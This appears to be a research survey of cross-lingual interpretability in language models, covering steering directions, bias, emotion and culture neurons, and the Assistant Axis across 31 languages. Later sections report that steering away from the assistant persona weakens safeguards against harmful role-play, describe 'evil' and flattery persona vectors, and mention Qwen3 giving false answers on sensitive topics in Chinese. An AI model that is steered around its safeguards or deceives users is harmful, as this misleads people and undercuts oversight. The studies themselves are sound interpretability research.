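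Image captions cause a further problem because the direction in every language points away from plain descriptions of pictures. Some of the similarity between languages therefore has nothing to do with a particular figure of speech. Liu and colleagues tested this in English and Chinese by steering with the average of the directions for the wrong figures of speech. To produce metaphors, for example, they used the directions for idiom, irony and sarcasm. The success rate was 16.1% without steering, 25.3% with the right directions and 22.8% with the wrong ones, so the wrong directions gave nearly three-quarters of the gain. In Llama and Ministral, the right and wrong directions worked almost equally well. Much of what these languages share may be a direction for expressive writing in general.

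A smaller experiment gives better evidence for metaphor itself. The researchers had a language model write 50 pairs of sentences in English and 50 in Chinese, each with a metaphorical sentence and a literal one that means about the same thing. One pair was "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally". In Qwen3-8B, the Chinese direction from these pairs raised the rate of metaphors in English from 30% to 83%, and the English direction raised the rate in Chinese from 49% to 83%. Captions can't explain this result, although the metaphorical sentences may still be more vivid or emotional than the literal ones.

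### Positive and negative sentiment

Sentiment might be easier to share across languages than slang or idioms, since every language has words for good and bad things. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* derives steering directions from lists of strongly positive and strongly negative words. One direction came from English words only, and another from words in all 11 languages. The researchers steered three small models, trained only to predict text, while the models continued neutral openings such as "He turned on the computer". A continuation counted as a success if it had the intended sentiment and was in the right language.

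The table gives the success rate with the English list, followed by the rate with the multilingual list.

| Model | Four high-resource languages | Four mid-resource languages | Three low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.2% → 87.0% | 69.3% → 71.8% | 39.3% → 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.8% → 40.7% | 20.9% → 23.4% | 5.6% → 5.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.8% → 42.8% | 25.1% → 26.5% | 7.2% → 6.6% |

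The multilingual list was significantly better for the mid-resource languages (Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian and Basque). For the low-resource languages (Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese), it was significantly better only in Gemma. Some individual differences were larger. The rate for Basque in Gemma rose from 54.7% to 60.7%, and the rate for Chinese in Qwen fell from 53.4% to 48.0%.

The small size of these differences matters more to the question of sharing than which list performed better. Only the English list tests whether sentiment transfers between languages, because the multilingual list contains words from every language tested. In Gemma, the English words alone controlled sentiment in Indonesian 82% of the time and in Estonian 78% of the time. Much of the sentiment direction must therefore work in all these languages.

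The multilingual list did better partly because its direction was applied more strongly. In Hausa, Gemma's success rate was 54.6% with the English direction and 58.9% with the multilingual one. When the researchers gave the English direction the same length and applied it at the same places in the model, its rate rose to 56.5%. The remaining 2.4-point difference was not statistically significant, although the multilingual direction produced the intended sentiment significantly more often when outputs were counted regardless of language.

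Success rates can be low even when sentiment transfers. In Gemma's Sundanese tests with the multilingual list, 64% of continuations had the right sentiment, but only 46% were in Sundanese, and 27% met both conditions. The model's weak command of Sundanese was part of the problem, and the strength of the push can add to it. Gemma's multilingual direction is about 2.5 times as long as its Javanese one, so a push that suits English may be too strong for Javanese even though the directions are nearly parallel.

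The word lists make the languages look somewhat more alike than they are. The lists for the other languages are machine translations of the English one and reuse its ratings of how positive each word is. The experiment can therefore show that the model connects translated words to the same sentiment, but not that it represents what Javanese speakers would consider positive.

### Honorifics in Japanese and Korean

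Casual and formal English differ mainly in wording, but Japanese and Korean build politeness into their grammar. Japanese has respectful verb forms for other people's actions, humble forms for one's own and polite forms for addressing the listener, so a speaker's choice depends on both the listener and the person the verb refers to. A single scale from informal to formal can't represent these choices. Kialy and colleagues showed that steering made Japanese text more casual, but not that it led the model to choose the right forms for the situation.

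As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared the internal parts that models use for honorifics in different languages. Earlier research on honorifics looked at models' outputs. *Politeness Stereotypes and Attack Vectors* (2023), for example, examines whether Japanese and Korean models associate levels of politeness with men or women.

The closest work on internal representations covers only Japanese. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studied TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model with 28 layers. Braun wrote 56 pairs of situations that call for different levels of politeness, such as a junior employee speaking to a client's senior manager. A simple classifier identified the appropriate level with 96% accuracy from the model's residual stream at the end of the description, before the model had written anything, compared with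 64% for a random direction.

This suggests that the model represents the social situation before it chooses a verb form. The same information would be useful in English, where the employee should also be more formal with a client, so it might be part of a shared core. But with so few examples, the classifier could instead have learned to recognize words such as "manager". Braun also reports that the model's preferred ending changed with the situation in 93% of pairs, but that the model preferred the correct ending only 55% of the time in one situation and 34% in the other. If each pair offers the same two endings, these three figures are inconsistent. Braun describes a way to steer politeness but had not tested it, and planned to add matching English examples.

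A comparison between languages would also need a better judge. *LoCar* (2026), which evaluates assistants for cars, reports that language models often confuse two neighboring levels of Korean politeness, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. The models' agreement with human judges averaged 0.69 and rose to 0.94 when the researchers added rules that check word endings. A researcher could use similar rules to test for sharing by computing a direction for deferential speech from Korean examples, adding it while the model writes Japanese, and counting how often the verb endings change.

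## Social bias, emotion and culture

Slang and metaphor mostly concern wording, while prejudice, emotion and cultural knowledge also affect what a model says. If models handle meaning in shared middle layers, languages should therefore share more of the machinery for these than for slang and metaphor. Yet the neurons researchers find involved in one language usually overlap little with those in another. Some of the missing overlap may be due to content rather than language, since the material often differs in both. People in Manila and Berlin, for example, hold different stereotypes and celebrate different holidays.

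### Bias neurons in four languages

Gamboa and colleagues used their gradient method to list 500 bias neurons for each of four languages in three models. The lists for any two languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of their neurons. English and Chinese shared the most, with 30.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, about 20% in Gemma 3 4B and 16.8% in Olmo 3 7B. Pairs that included Filipino shared the least. Chinese and Filipino, for example, shared 12% in Llama and 6.6% in Olmo.

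The researchers also sorted the same prompts into seven kinds of bias and listed the neurons for each. These lists shared between 11.4% and 80.8% of their neurons. In Gemma, the lists for age bias and disability bias shared 43.2%, about twice as much as the lists for English and Chinese. Gamboa and colleagues conclude that the neurons for bias are largely distinct in each language, and that models encode bias more similarly in languages with a lot of training text.

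Even the lowest overlap is well above chance. In Olmo, a 6.6% overlap is 33 of 500 neurons. Two random lists of 500 from its roughly 352,000 neurons would share fewer than one on average, or about 11 if both were drawn only from the last two layers. The lists are mostly different, but they overlap too much to conclude that the model stores bias separately for each language.

Comparing the overlap between languages with the overlap between kinds of bias also makes the languages look especially far apart. The lists for age and religion both come from English, Chinese and German prompts, so a neuron that helps the model write English words can be on both. The English and Chinese lists come from prompts with different words, so they are less likely to share such neurons. The gradient method picks neurons that affect the choice between two words, and in Llama most of them are in the last two layers.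 Many may only turn a judgment from earlier layers into a word of the right language, and that judgment could be shared across languages. A researcher could check this by scoring the neurons on the same pairs of words in harmless sentences and discarding those that matter there too.

### What the Filipino data can show

The Filipino prompts cover only gender and sexual orientation, which make up 58% of the English prompts, 34% of the Chinese and 31% of the German. Comparing the Chinese and Filipino lists therefore partly means comparing prejudice about nationality or class with prejudice about gender.

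A change of topic can greatly reduce the share of neurons in common. In Llama, some kinds of bias shared only 11.4% of their neurons, slightly less than Chinese and Filipino did. But in Olmo, each kind shared an average of 37% to 49% with the others, so topic alone is unlikely to explain an overlap as low as 6.6%. Gamboa and colleagues have between 200 and 400 prompts about gender in every language. Lists made only from these prompts would remove the difference in topics, but the stereotypes themselves could still differ.

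Filipino is also the only one of the four languages not classed as high-resource. Its low overlap could reflect its small share of the training text, but one language with incomplete data can't establish a general rule.

Silencing neurons gives some evidence that the languages share bias-related machinery. Gamboa and colleagues silenced a single set of 500 neurons in each model, chosen using the prompts in all four languages. The table shows the bias scores before and after silencing.

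| Language of the test | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.37 → 0.05 | 0.54 → 0.48 | 0.40 → 0.36 |
| Chinese | 0.62 → 0.12 | 0.62 → 0.46 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| German | 0.21 → −0.01 | 0.58 → 0.37 | 0.55 → 0.52 |
| Filipino | 0.34 → 0.00 | 0.58 → 0.48 | 0.41 → 0.18 |

The score fell in every language. In Olmo, which lost little general ability, it fell most in Filipino, although Filipino supplied less than a quarter of the prompts. But the combined list could contain some neurons for each language. The tests also differ in scope, since the German one covers only gender and the Chinese one covers all seven kinds of bias. Silencing only the English list and testing the model in Filipino would be more informative, but Gamboa and colleagues report no such test.

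They also compared how the neurons were distributed across layers. In Llama, the distribution of the English neurons nearly matched that of the combined list, with Chinese the next closest, then German, then Filipino. This may be partly because English supplied the most prompts to the combined list. Neurons for prejudice about disability were more common in early layers than those for other kinds of prejudice.

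In Olmo, the spread across layers barely changed over eight versions saved during later training. Gamboa and colleagues infer that models mostly learn these patterns while learning to predict text. That is plausible, but the neurons within each layer could have changed without affecting the layer totals.

### Removing a direction instead of neurons

A model can use different neurons in two languages to write the same direction, so low neuron overlap does not show whether the languages share a direction for bias. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods that find and remove gender-related directions in a model's representations of short biographies. A classifier then predicts each person's profession. The paper measures bias as the difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identifies their profession.

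With one method, removing the English direction from Llama 3.1 8B reduced this gap from 13.7 to 13.0 percentage points in English. The gap rose slightly in German, from 26.8 to 27.0, and in French, from 25.0 to 25.1. The method barely worked in English, so its failure in German and French is only weak evidence for separate directions. In multilingual BERT, the same procedure reduced the gap by 1.9 points in English, 0.8 in French and 4.5 in German.

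Shao and colleagues' own method removes directions repeatedly, using different combinations of languages, such as English, German and French together and then each one alone. They assume that every language mixes a few common components in its own proportions, so a direction from one language fits another only roughly. Their method reduced bias more than removal based on a single language, even in languages it had no data for.

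Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, instead trained an autoencoder on translated TED talks to align English, French, German and Dutch representations, then removed bias in the aligned space. This transferred between languages better than removing bias directly from the model's representations. The languages may therefore arrange gender in a similar way without using exactly the same direction. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues had to rotate one model's stream before another could use it.

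### Emotion words in English and Chinese

Emotions can be matched more closely across languages, because both English and Chinese have words for fear and joy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, compared autoencoder features for 26 emotions in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They started from databases in which people had named the words they associate with a given word. For each emotion, they chose up to ten associated words whose features were most similar to those of the emotion's name. They then listed every feature active for any of these words and merged the lists for all 26 emotions.

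The table gives the results for Llama with an autoencoder of 32,768 features. The chance column shows how many features two random lists of the same lengths would share.

| Layer | English features | Chinese features | Shared | Shared by chance | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10,573 | 11,723 | 7,860 | 3,783 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 7,796 | 9,628 | 5,089 | 2,291 | 0.41 |
| 23 | 3,790 | 4,799 | 1,765 | 555 | 0.26 |

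The overlap is high in the early layers and falls toward the output, as expected if late layers depend more on the language. A larger autoencoder, with 131,072 features, lowers the Jaccard index at layer 7 from 0.54 to 0.30, perhaps because it splits some shared features into English and Chinese ones.

These are "emotion features" only in a loose sense. At layer 7, the English list contains about a third of all the features in the autoencoder, and in one Gemma layer, half. Wu and colleagues kept every active feature without removing those also active for neutral words, so a feature that responds to any single word or any adjective could be on both lists. A comparison with lists made from furniture names would show how much of the overlap is due to emotion.

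The researchers partly addressed this by using the features to predict word ratings from large surveys. The ratings covered valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how calm or agitated it makes people feel). Features on both lists predicted the ratings about as well as the full set of features did, and better than features on neither list. A statistical model trained on English words could also predict the ratings of Chinese words, though less accurately than those of English words. The two languages therefore share something useful for judging emotion, but it may not be a feature for emotion itself. A shared feature for funerals, for example, would also help to identify unpleasant words.

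Wu and colleagues then steered the models toward six emotions as the models wrote English sentences, and stronger steering produced more of the intended emotion. For Chinese, they give only a few examples. In one, an athlete describes emptiness and sorrow instead of excitement after an unexpected win. The paper is inconsistent about whether the directions for these examples came from English or Chinese, so the examples are weak evidence on whether directions transfer between the two languages.

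*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports clearer transfer for recognizing emotion. A function vector is a direction computed from worked examples of a task. Adding a vector computed from examples in one language improved emotion recognition in another. However, the vector may mainly encode the task of labeling emotions, and a model could represent that task the same way across languages even if it represented anger differently in each.

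### Emotion neurons in speech

The most extensive test of emotion neurons across languages is *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Koehn and colleagues, 2026), which studied four models that take speech recordings as input. The models had to classify each clip as angry, fearful, happy, neutral or sad. The researchers used clips in Amharic, Moroccan Arabic, Bengali, English, Italian, Mandarin, Polish and Urdu to find the neurons, and kept French, German, Persian and Russian for testing only.

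They used only clips that the model had classified correctly, and gave each neuron the score

score = how often it is active for its most frequent emotion − how often it is active for the next one

A neuron that is active on 40% of angry tokens, 25% of sad tokens and a smaller share of tokens for each other emotion would score 0.15 for anger. The researchers listed the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion in each language. The Jaccard index between two languages' lists was mostly below 0.10 and never much above 0.15.

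If these lists reflected separate mechanisms, silencing the English list should have little effect in Urdu. For each emotion, Zhao and colleagues measured how much accuracy changed when they silenced that emotion's neurons, then subtracted the average change when they silenced the neurons for other emotions. The subtraction removes damage that affects all emotions equally. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points, for Kimi-Audio, the model with the highest accuracy before any neurons were silenced.

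| Neurons silenced | English speech | Urdu speech | Moroccan Arabic speech | Persian speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English list | −13.2 | −15.4 | −16.0 | −21.2 |
| Urdu list | −10.3 | −15.9 | −15.9 | −21.3 |
| Moroccan Arabic list | −2.1 | −2.9 | −6.5 | −2.0 |
| Combined list | −14.0 | −19.0 | −19.6 | −28.5 |

The English list of neurons worked almost as well in Urdu as the Urdu list did, and both had a strong effect in Persian, a language the researchers had not used to find neurons. In Moroccan Arabic, the English list was more than twice as effective as the Moroccan Arabic list. Each list seems to be an incomplete sample of a larger group of neurons that matter in many languages, and some samples are better than others.

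For the combined list, the researchers averaged each neuron's scores over the languages and subtracted a small penalty if the scores varied. Multiplying these neurons' activations by 1.5 also favored the intended emotion. In Kimi-Audio, the average effect was 7.0 points, compared with 5.4 for the best single-language list. In Qwen2.5-Omni, however, the English and Mandarin lists had slightly larger effects on average than the combined list.

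Ranking neurons by their weakest score in any language worked much worse in most of the models. In Kimi-Audio, silencing the neurons chosen this way had an average effect of −7.2 points, compared with −17.6 for the combined list. Requiring neurons to stand out in every language can therefore exclude much of the shared machinery, because a single noisy score is enough to remove a neuron.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much of the neurons' response to emotion is the same in every language. They split each neuron's activity into parts:

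activity = usual level + effect of the language + effect of the emotion + effect of that emotion in that language

shared proportion = variance of the emotion effect ÷ (variance of the emotion effect + variance of the last effect)

The shared proportion was 30% in Qwen2.5-Omni, 52% in Kimi-Audio and 59% in MiniCPM-o. The rest varied from one set of recordings to another. Each language had only one set, so some of this variation may come from the recordings rather than the languages. For example, the English clips come from podcasts, while the Italian speakers were acting out emotions. Similarity between languages depended at least as much on whether the speech was acted or natural as on how closely related the languages were.

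MiniCPM-o classified almost everything as neutral and recognized fear in fewer than 1% of fearful clips, so its high shared proportion is weaker evidence of shared machinery than it seems. Speech also provides cues that text lacks. An angry person may shout in any language, so neurons that respond to shouting would transfer even if the model handled angry words separately in each language.

### Separating culture from language

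Cultural knowledge is the hardest case, because the content is supposed to differ. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate it from language by subtraction. They applied the entropy method to Wikipedia text in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian to find language neurons. They then applied it to a collection of texts about the values, customs, idioms and literature of the six corresponding cultures. A "pure" culture neuron is one on a culture's list but not on the list for its language:

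pure German culture neurons = German culture neurons − German language neurons

On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure, and these were mostly in the upper layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, silencing the pure neurons made the model worse at predicting texts from the corresponding culture. The effect was about 76% as large as that of silencing all culture neurons. Silencing the pure neurons had little effect on texts from other cultures, and silencing random neurons did almost nothing.

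The culture and language lists differ, but that doesn't show that the neurons found only on the culture list represent culture. The cultural texts include dialects, slang, poetry and polite phrases, which are rare in Wikipedia, so a neuron for informal German could easily be on the culture list and not on the language list. The cut-off also matters, since a neuron just inside the top 1% for culture and just outside it for language counts as pure. Namazifard and Galke tested the model with silenced neurons only on the cultural texts, so their results don't show whether its ordinary German remained intact.

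The paper reports no pure culture neuron common to all six cultures and concludes that cultural representations are highly specific. But the entropy method would reject a neuron that helps the model recall customs from anywhere in the world, because that neuron would be active for all six cultures.

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, did find such neurons. They used English multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries, so the culture changed while the language stayed the same. They scored each neuron by estimating how much it raises the probability of the right answer, then subtracted its score when the model saw only the answer options. They also removed neurons that mainly track country names, which they identified using short stories in which, for example, someone applies for internships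 in two countries and hears back from only one.

The general culture neurons made up less than 1% of each model and were mostly in the early to middle layers. Silencing them lowered scores on cultural tests by up to 30% but had little effect on most general language tests. The researchers chose the neurons using questions about food, work and sport, but silencing them also lowered scores on questions about education, family and holidays, and on questions in other languages. Yamamoto and colleagues also found neurons for particular countries, which affected knowledge of related cultures as well.

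The two results are compatible if a model uses shared machinery to recall cultural knowledge and more specific neurons for the knowledge itself. Yamamoto and colleagues give stronger evidence for the shared machinery, because the neurons they identified in one language also mattered in others.

### How much comes from content?

The raw overlap figures exaggerate the disagreement between bias and emotion, because the lists differ greatly in length. A fairer comparison subtracts the overlap expected by chance:

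corrected overlap = (shared − shared by chance) ÷ (length of the shorter list − shared by chance)

The result is 0 at the chance level and 1 if the shorter list lies entirely within the longer one.

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion features, English and Chinese, layer 7 of Llama 3 8B | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| The same at layer 23 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Bias neurons, English and Chinese, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.31 |
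| Emotion neurons in speech, most pairs of languages | below 0.10 | below 0.18 |
| Bias neurons, Chinese and Filipino, Olmo 3 7B | 0.03 | 0.06 |

For English and Chinese in Llama, the late emotion features and the bias neurons, which are also mostly in late layers, look fairly similar. The lowest values come from comparisons that used different topics or different kinds of recordings. This is consistent with content accounting for much of the difference, but the studies also differ in their models, units and selection methods.

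Zada (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used the same story in English, Chinese and French. Models trained on entirely different languages represented it similarly, especially in their middle layers. Separate models share no neurons, so this shows only that the same content can lead to similar representations. It also suggests that low similarity between two languages is hard to interpret when the texts differ in content.

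None of the studies on bias, emotion or culture allows a reliable estimate of how much of the missing overlap comes from content. To measure it, researchers could write stereotypes common in the Philippines and stereotypes common in the United States in both Filipino and English, then list the neurons for each of the four sets. The two lists for Philippine stereotypes would be similar if content mattered most, while the two English lists would be similar if language mattered most.

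## The assistant persona compared in 31 languages

An assistant's character is easier to compare across languages than bias or culture, because developers usually want it to be the same everywhere and researchers can ask the same questions in every language. In November 2026, Yoo and colleagues compared the direction for the assistant persona across 31 languages in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The directions were related but far from identical, and those least similar to the English one were mostly for languages with little text on the web.

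The study adapts two methods developed in English, one for single traits and one for the assistant as a whole. Both produce directions rather than identifying neurons or tracing a circuit.

### A direction for one trait

Anthropic's persona vectors are mean-difference directions for traits such as flattery. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use the method for four traits, including "evil", which they define as actively harming or manipulating people. The steps are to

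1. write opposing instructions, one that brings the trait out and one that suppresses it, in several phrasings,
2. have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction,
3. have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and keep only answers that pass on both,
4. average the residual stream at one layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for each kind of instruction, and
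5. subtract the average without the trait from the average with it.

One question asks what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash. An evil answer is to keep the money and return the wallet empty. If the model refused to give an evil answer and recommended returning everything, that answer would bring the two averages closer together, so the judge has to remove it.

Anthropic tested the method mainly on evil, flattery and the tendency to make up facts, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the vector for evil made the models talk about unethical acts. The vector was also active before a reply began, so Anthropic could use it to predict which character a model was about to adopt.

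Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B saved during pretraining. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but they could still steer the finished assistant. A low cosine between the vectors for two languages therefore doesn't prove that they have different effects.

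### A direction for the whole assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for what separates the default assistant from every other character a model can play. They listed 275 characters, such as editor, consultant, jester and ghost, and had another model write five instructions for each. The model under study then answered 240 questions under each instruction, for a total of 1,200 answers per character. One question was how it views people who take credit for others' work.

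A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model fully played the character, played it while still calling itself an AI, or didn't play it at all. Lu and colleagues averaged the stream over the fully role-played answers to get one vector per character, leaving out characters with fewer than ten such answers. For the default assistant, they used answers to the same questions with no instruction or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". Then they computed

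Assistant Axis = average stream of the default assistant − average of the character vectors

The Assistant Axis is similar to the direction along which the character vectors vary most. Lu and colleagues found consultants, reviewers and evaluators at one end of that direction and ghosts, bards and tricksters at the other. The cosine between the two directions was above 0.71 at the middle layer of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the three models they studied.

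Steering along the axis changed who the model claimed to be. When Qwen3-32B was asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. Steered away from the assistant end, it claimed to come from São Paulo. Steering toward the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a user told them to play a harmful character.

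A model's position on the axis doesn't show which character it is playing. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, though a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues also think a single straight direction probably misses part of what makes up the assistant.

### The same procedure in 31 languages

Yoo and colleagues repeated the procedure with 30 of the characters and 50 of the questions, chosen at random. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, translated the instructions and questions into 30 languages. Qwen3-32B answered in each language, a judge model selected the answers that fully played the role, and the researchers computed a separate axis for every language at layer 32 of 64. The smaller sample made little difference in English, where the new axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with Lu and colleagues' published axis.

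The subtraction cancels any constant vector that the model adds to all text in a language, so the axes can't differ just because the model represents which language it is using.

The axes still differ between languages. Their cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Random noise explains little of this difference. Repeat measurements had cosines of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, and correcting for that noise raises the Swahili figure only to about 0.41, an angle of about 66°. This is far above chance, so the Swahili and English axes clearly share something, but the shared part accounts for only about 17% of the Swahili axis's squared length (0.41²).

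To compute persona vectors for the assistant, Yoo and colleagues contrast it with just five characters from the far end of the axis. The table compares the two methods. High-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and low-resource languages each make up less than 0.1%.

| Languages | Assistant Axis, cosine with English | Persona vector, cosine with English | Length of persona vector |
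|---|---|---|---|
| 11 high-resource | 0.846 | 0.918 | 17.5 |
| 10 medium-resource | 0.777 | 0.860 | 13.1 |
| 9 low-resource | 0.577 | 0.713 | 8.9 |

Both methods put the groups in the same order, but the persona vectors look more alike across languages. How much of the assistant persona seems to be shared therefore depends on which characters the researcher contrasts it with. The claim that low-resource languages differ more from English is better supported than any single cosine similarity.

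### What the axes have in common

To find out what the axes represent, Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a direction makes the model more likely to write. In 26 of the 31 languages, the word that best matched the assistant end of the axis was "recommendations" or "policies". In four more it was "activities", "actions" or "subsidies". Chinese was the only exception. Most of the axes seem to contain something like offering help or advice, even where their cosine similarity with the English axis is low.

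An autoencoder feature for explanatory, encyclopedia-like phrasing was among the ten closest to the assistant end of the axis in 28 languages, and one for vivid, poetic language was among the ten closest to the opposite end in 24. Some of what the axes share may therefore be a difference in style between explaining and storytelling, which isn't specific to the assistant's character. The feature descriptions come from automatic analysis of mostly English text, so they are only approximate.

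English is also less central than the comparison with English suggests. The axes of the 29 languages other than English and Chinese have an average cosine of 0.785 with one another, slightly higher than their cosine of about 0.75 with the English axis. If they had only their similarity to English in common, the average would be about 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56, so they must also share a component that the English axis lacks.

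Sentiment directions look more uniform across languages than the assistant persona, but the gap is much smaller than the raw figures suggest. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, even Javanese has a cosine of 0.937 in Qwen3, measured against a direction pooled from many languages rather than against English. The 29 assistant axes would have an average cosine of about 0.89 with their own pooled direction.

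### The link with web text

Yoo and colleagues then correlated each language's share of Common Crawl with three quantities: the cosine between the language's axis and the English axis, the length of the language's axis, and how far the default state in that language lies toward the assistant end of the English axis. They repeated this in Gemma, whose developers trained it mainly in English, and in Llama, which officially supports eight languages.

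| Model | Direction | Length | Default state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.774 | 0.904 | 0.831 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.862 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.482 | 0.529 | 0.657 |

The trend appears in all three models but is clearly weaker in Llama. The correlations measure only how well two orderings match. They would be just as high if the cosines ran from 0.95 to 0.99, so they don't show that the axes in Gemma and Llama differ from the English axis as much as those in Qwen3-32B do.

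The length of an axis is the distance between the default assistant and the average role-played character, so a shorter axis means the model's residual stream changes less when it takes on a role. Part of the trend in axis length arises because the whole residual stream is longer in some languages than in others, averaging 123 in Greek and 184 in Chinese. When Yoo and colleagues divided each axis's length by the length of that language's stream, the correlation fell from 0.904 to 0.820, so most of the trend remained.

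Web text may not be the cause. Yoo and colleagues had no access to Qwen's training data, and Common Crawl is a stand-in for it. They suggest that the training text may portray assistants and AI systems differently in each language, or that later training may include many more conversations in some languages than in others.

Work in English makes the explanation based on early training plausible. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from finished models and used it to steer versions that had only been trained to predict text. Steering toward the assistant end made these models describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The axis seems to build on human roles in the training text, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results suggest that models can learn such roles very early. If a model is trained on far fewer texts in Swahili than in English in which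 a consultant gives advice, it may form a different or vaguer representation of that role in Swahili. Testing this would require training models on different mixtures of text, with controlled amounts of assistant-like writing in each language.

### A threshold set in English

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep a model in character, with a method they call activation capping. It sets a lower limit τ on how far the stream points toward the assistant end. If the stream falls short, the method adds just enough of the axis to reach the limit:

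new stream = stream + (τ − position on the axis) × axis at unit length

The method changes the stream only if its position is below τ, in which case it pushes the stream up to τ. With τ = 40, for instance, a stream at 33 would be pushed up by 7. Lu and colleagues collected the positions of 912,000 English answers, some from the default assistant and some role-played, and set τ at the 25th percentile. In Qwen3-32B, the method worked best at layers 46 to 53.

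Yoo and colleagues compared the model's average default state in each language with this English threshold. The average was above the threshold in English and below it in the other 30 languages, and it tended to be furthest below in languages with little web text. The method would therefore intervene on the model's ordinary behavior in every language except English.

According to Lu and colleagues, however, the 25th percentile is close to the default assistant's average position in English. A language would therefore fall below the threshold if its default answers were even slightly less assistant-like than English ones by this measure. The size of the gap is more informative than the count of 30. With the persona-vector method, the default state's average position was 47 in high-resource languages, 37 in medium-resource ones and 20 in low-resource ones.

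A low position also doesn't prove that the model is closer to playing a role. Yoo and colleagues measured the default state without subtracting anything, so their measurement still includes the vector that the model adds to all Swahili text. If that vector points slightly away from the English assistant end, it lowers the position of every Swahili answer, whether the model is playing a shaman or answering as the default assistant. The shorter axes are better evidence that the default assistant and the role-played characters are close together in low-resource languages, because each one compares the two within a single language.

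These differences have a modest effect on behavior. Steering the model away from the assistant end of a language's own axis weakened its safeguards slightly more than doing the same with the English axis.

### The Chinese exception

Chinese has one of the largest shares of web text in the study, but the cosine between its axis and the English one is only 0.621, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its average cosine with the other 29 languages is 0.509. In other respects, Chinese looks like a very well-supported language. Its axis is the longest, at 28.25 compared with 23.17 for English, and its default state is closer to the English assistant end than any other non-English language's.

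For the two customers with broken heaters, this means Qwen3-32B has a well-defined assistant persona in both English and Chinese, but what sets it apart from other characters differs partly between the two languages.

Yoo and colleagues tentatively explain both the length and the direction of the Chinese axis. Alibaba probably trained Qwen on a larger share of Chinese text than the web contains, which could account for the length. The direction could be a result of training on politically sensitive topics. In Chinese, Qwen3 models refuse to answer questions on these topics or give false answers, even when they have the relevant knowledge. Training a model to do this could have changed its character more broadly, so that the Chinese assistant is partly defined by following rules. In support, Yoo and colleagues note that the Jacobian lens links the assistant end of the Chinese axis with the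 word "adherence".

This evidence is thin, because the same short list of words for the assistant end also includes a German word for erotica and a Spanish word for having sex, so "adherence" may be there by chance. The opposite end of the Chinese axis is linked with casual English words such as "really", "maybe", "funny" and "guys". In most other languages, that end is linked with literary Chinese words such as the one for "eternal". The Chinese axis may therefore separate formal from chatty writing, while the others separate practical from poetic writing. That would be a difference in style, which could arise without censorship. It would help to check whether Chinese also stands apart in Gemma and Llama, since neither comes from a Chinese company.

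The Chinese axis seems to have little of the component that the other 29 languages share. Given its cosine of 0.621 with English, Chinese should have a cosine of about 0.46 with the other languages if it shared only the English-like part with them, and the actual figure is 0.509. This suggests that machine translation doesn't explain the component, because all the non-English prompts were translated, including the Chinese ones. Perhaps Qwen's developers gave it plenty of assistant training in English and Chinese and much less in other languages. Translating the English prompts into another language and back, then recomputing the English axis, would show more directly what translation contributes.

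### Weak languages and weak measurements

A model that writes Swahili badly may also be bad at playing a shaman in Swahili, and the axis would then reflect its poor role-playing rather than a different assistant persona. The judge rated 82.4% of the role-play answers in high-resource languages as fully role-played, but only 37.9% in low-resource languages. The low-resource axes are therefore based on much less material, and possibly on characters that are easier to play.

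Yoo and colleagues responded by recomputing every axis from all the role-play answers, regardless of the judge's rating. The correlations with web text hardly changed, at 0.774 for direction and 0.908 for length. The uneven number of answers is therefore not the main cause, but weak acting still could be, since the unfiltered answers include many in which the model barely played its role.

The filter may also let weak role-play through. The judge's instructions allow an answer to count as fully role-played if it doesn't mention being an AI. A bland Swahili answer about keeping friends could pass even if it differed little from a default answer. Including such answers would shorten the axis and make its direction less distinct. A better check would compare only answers that native speakers find equally convincing in each language.

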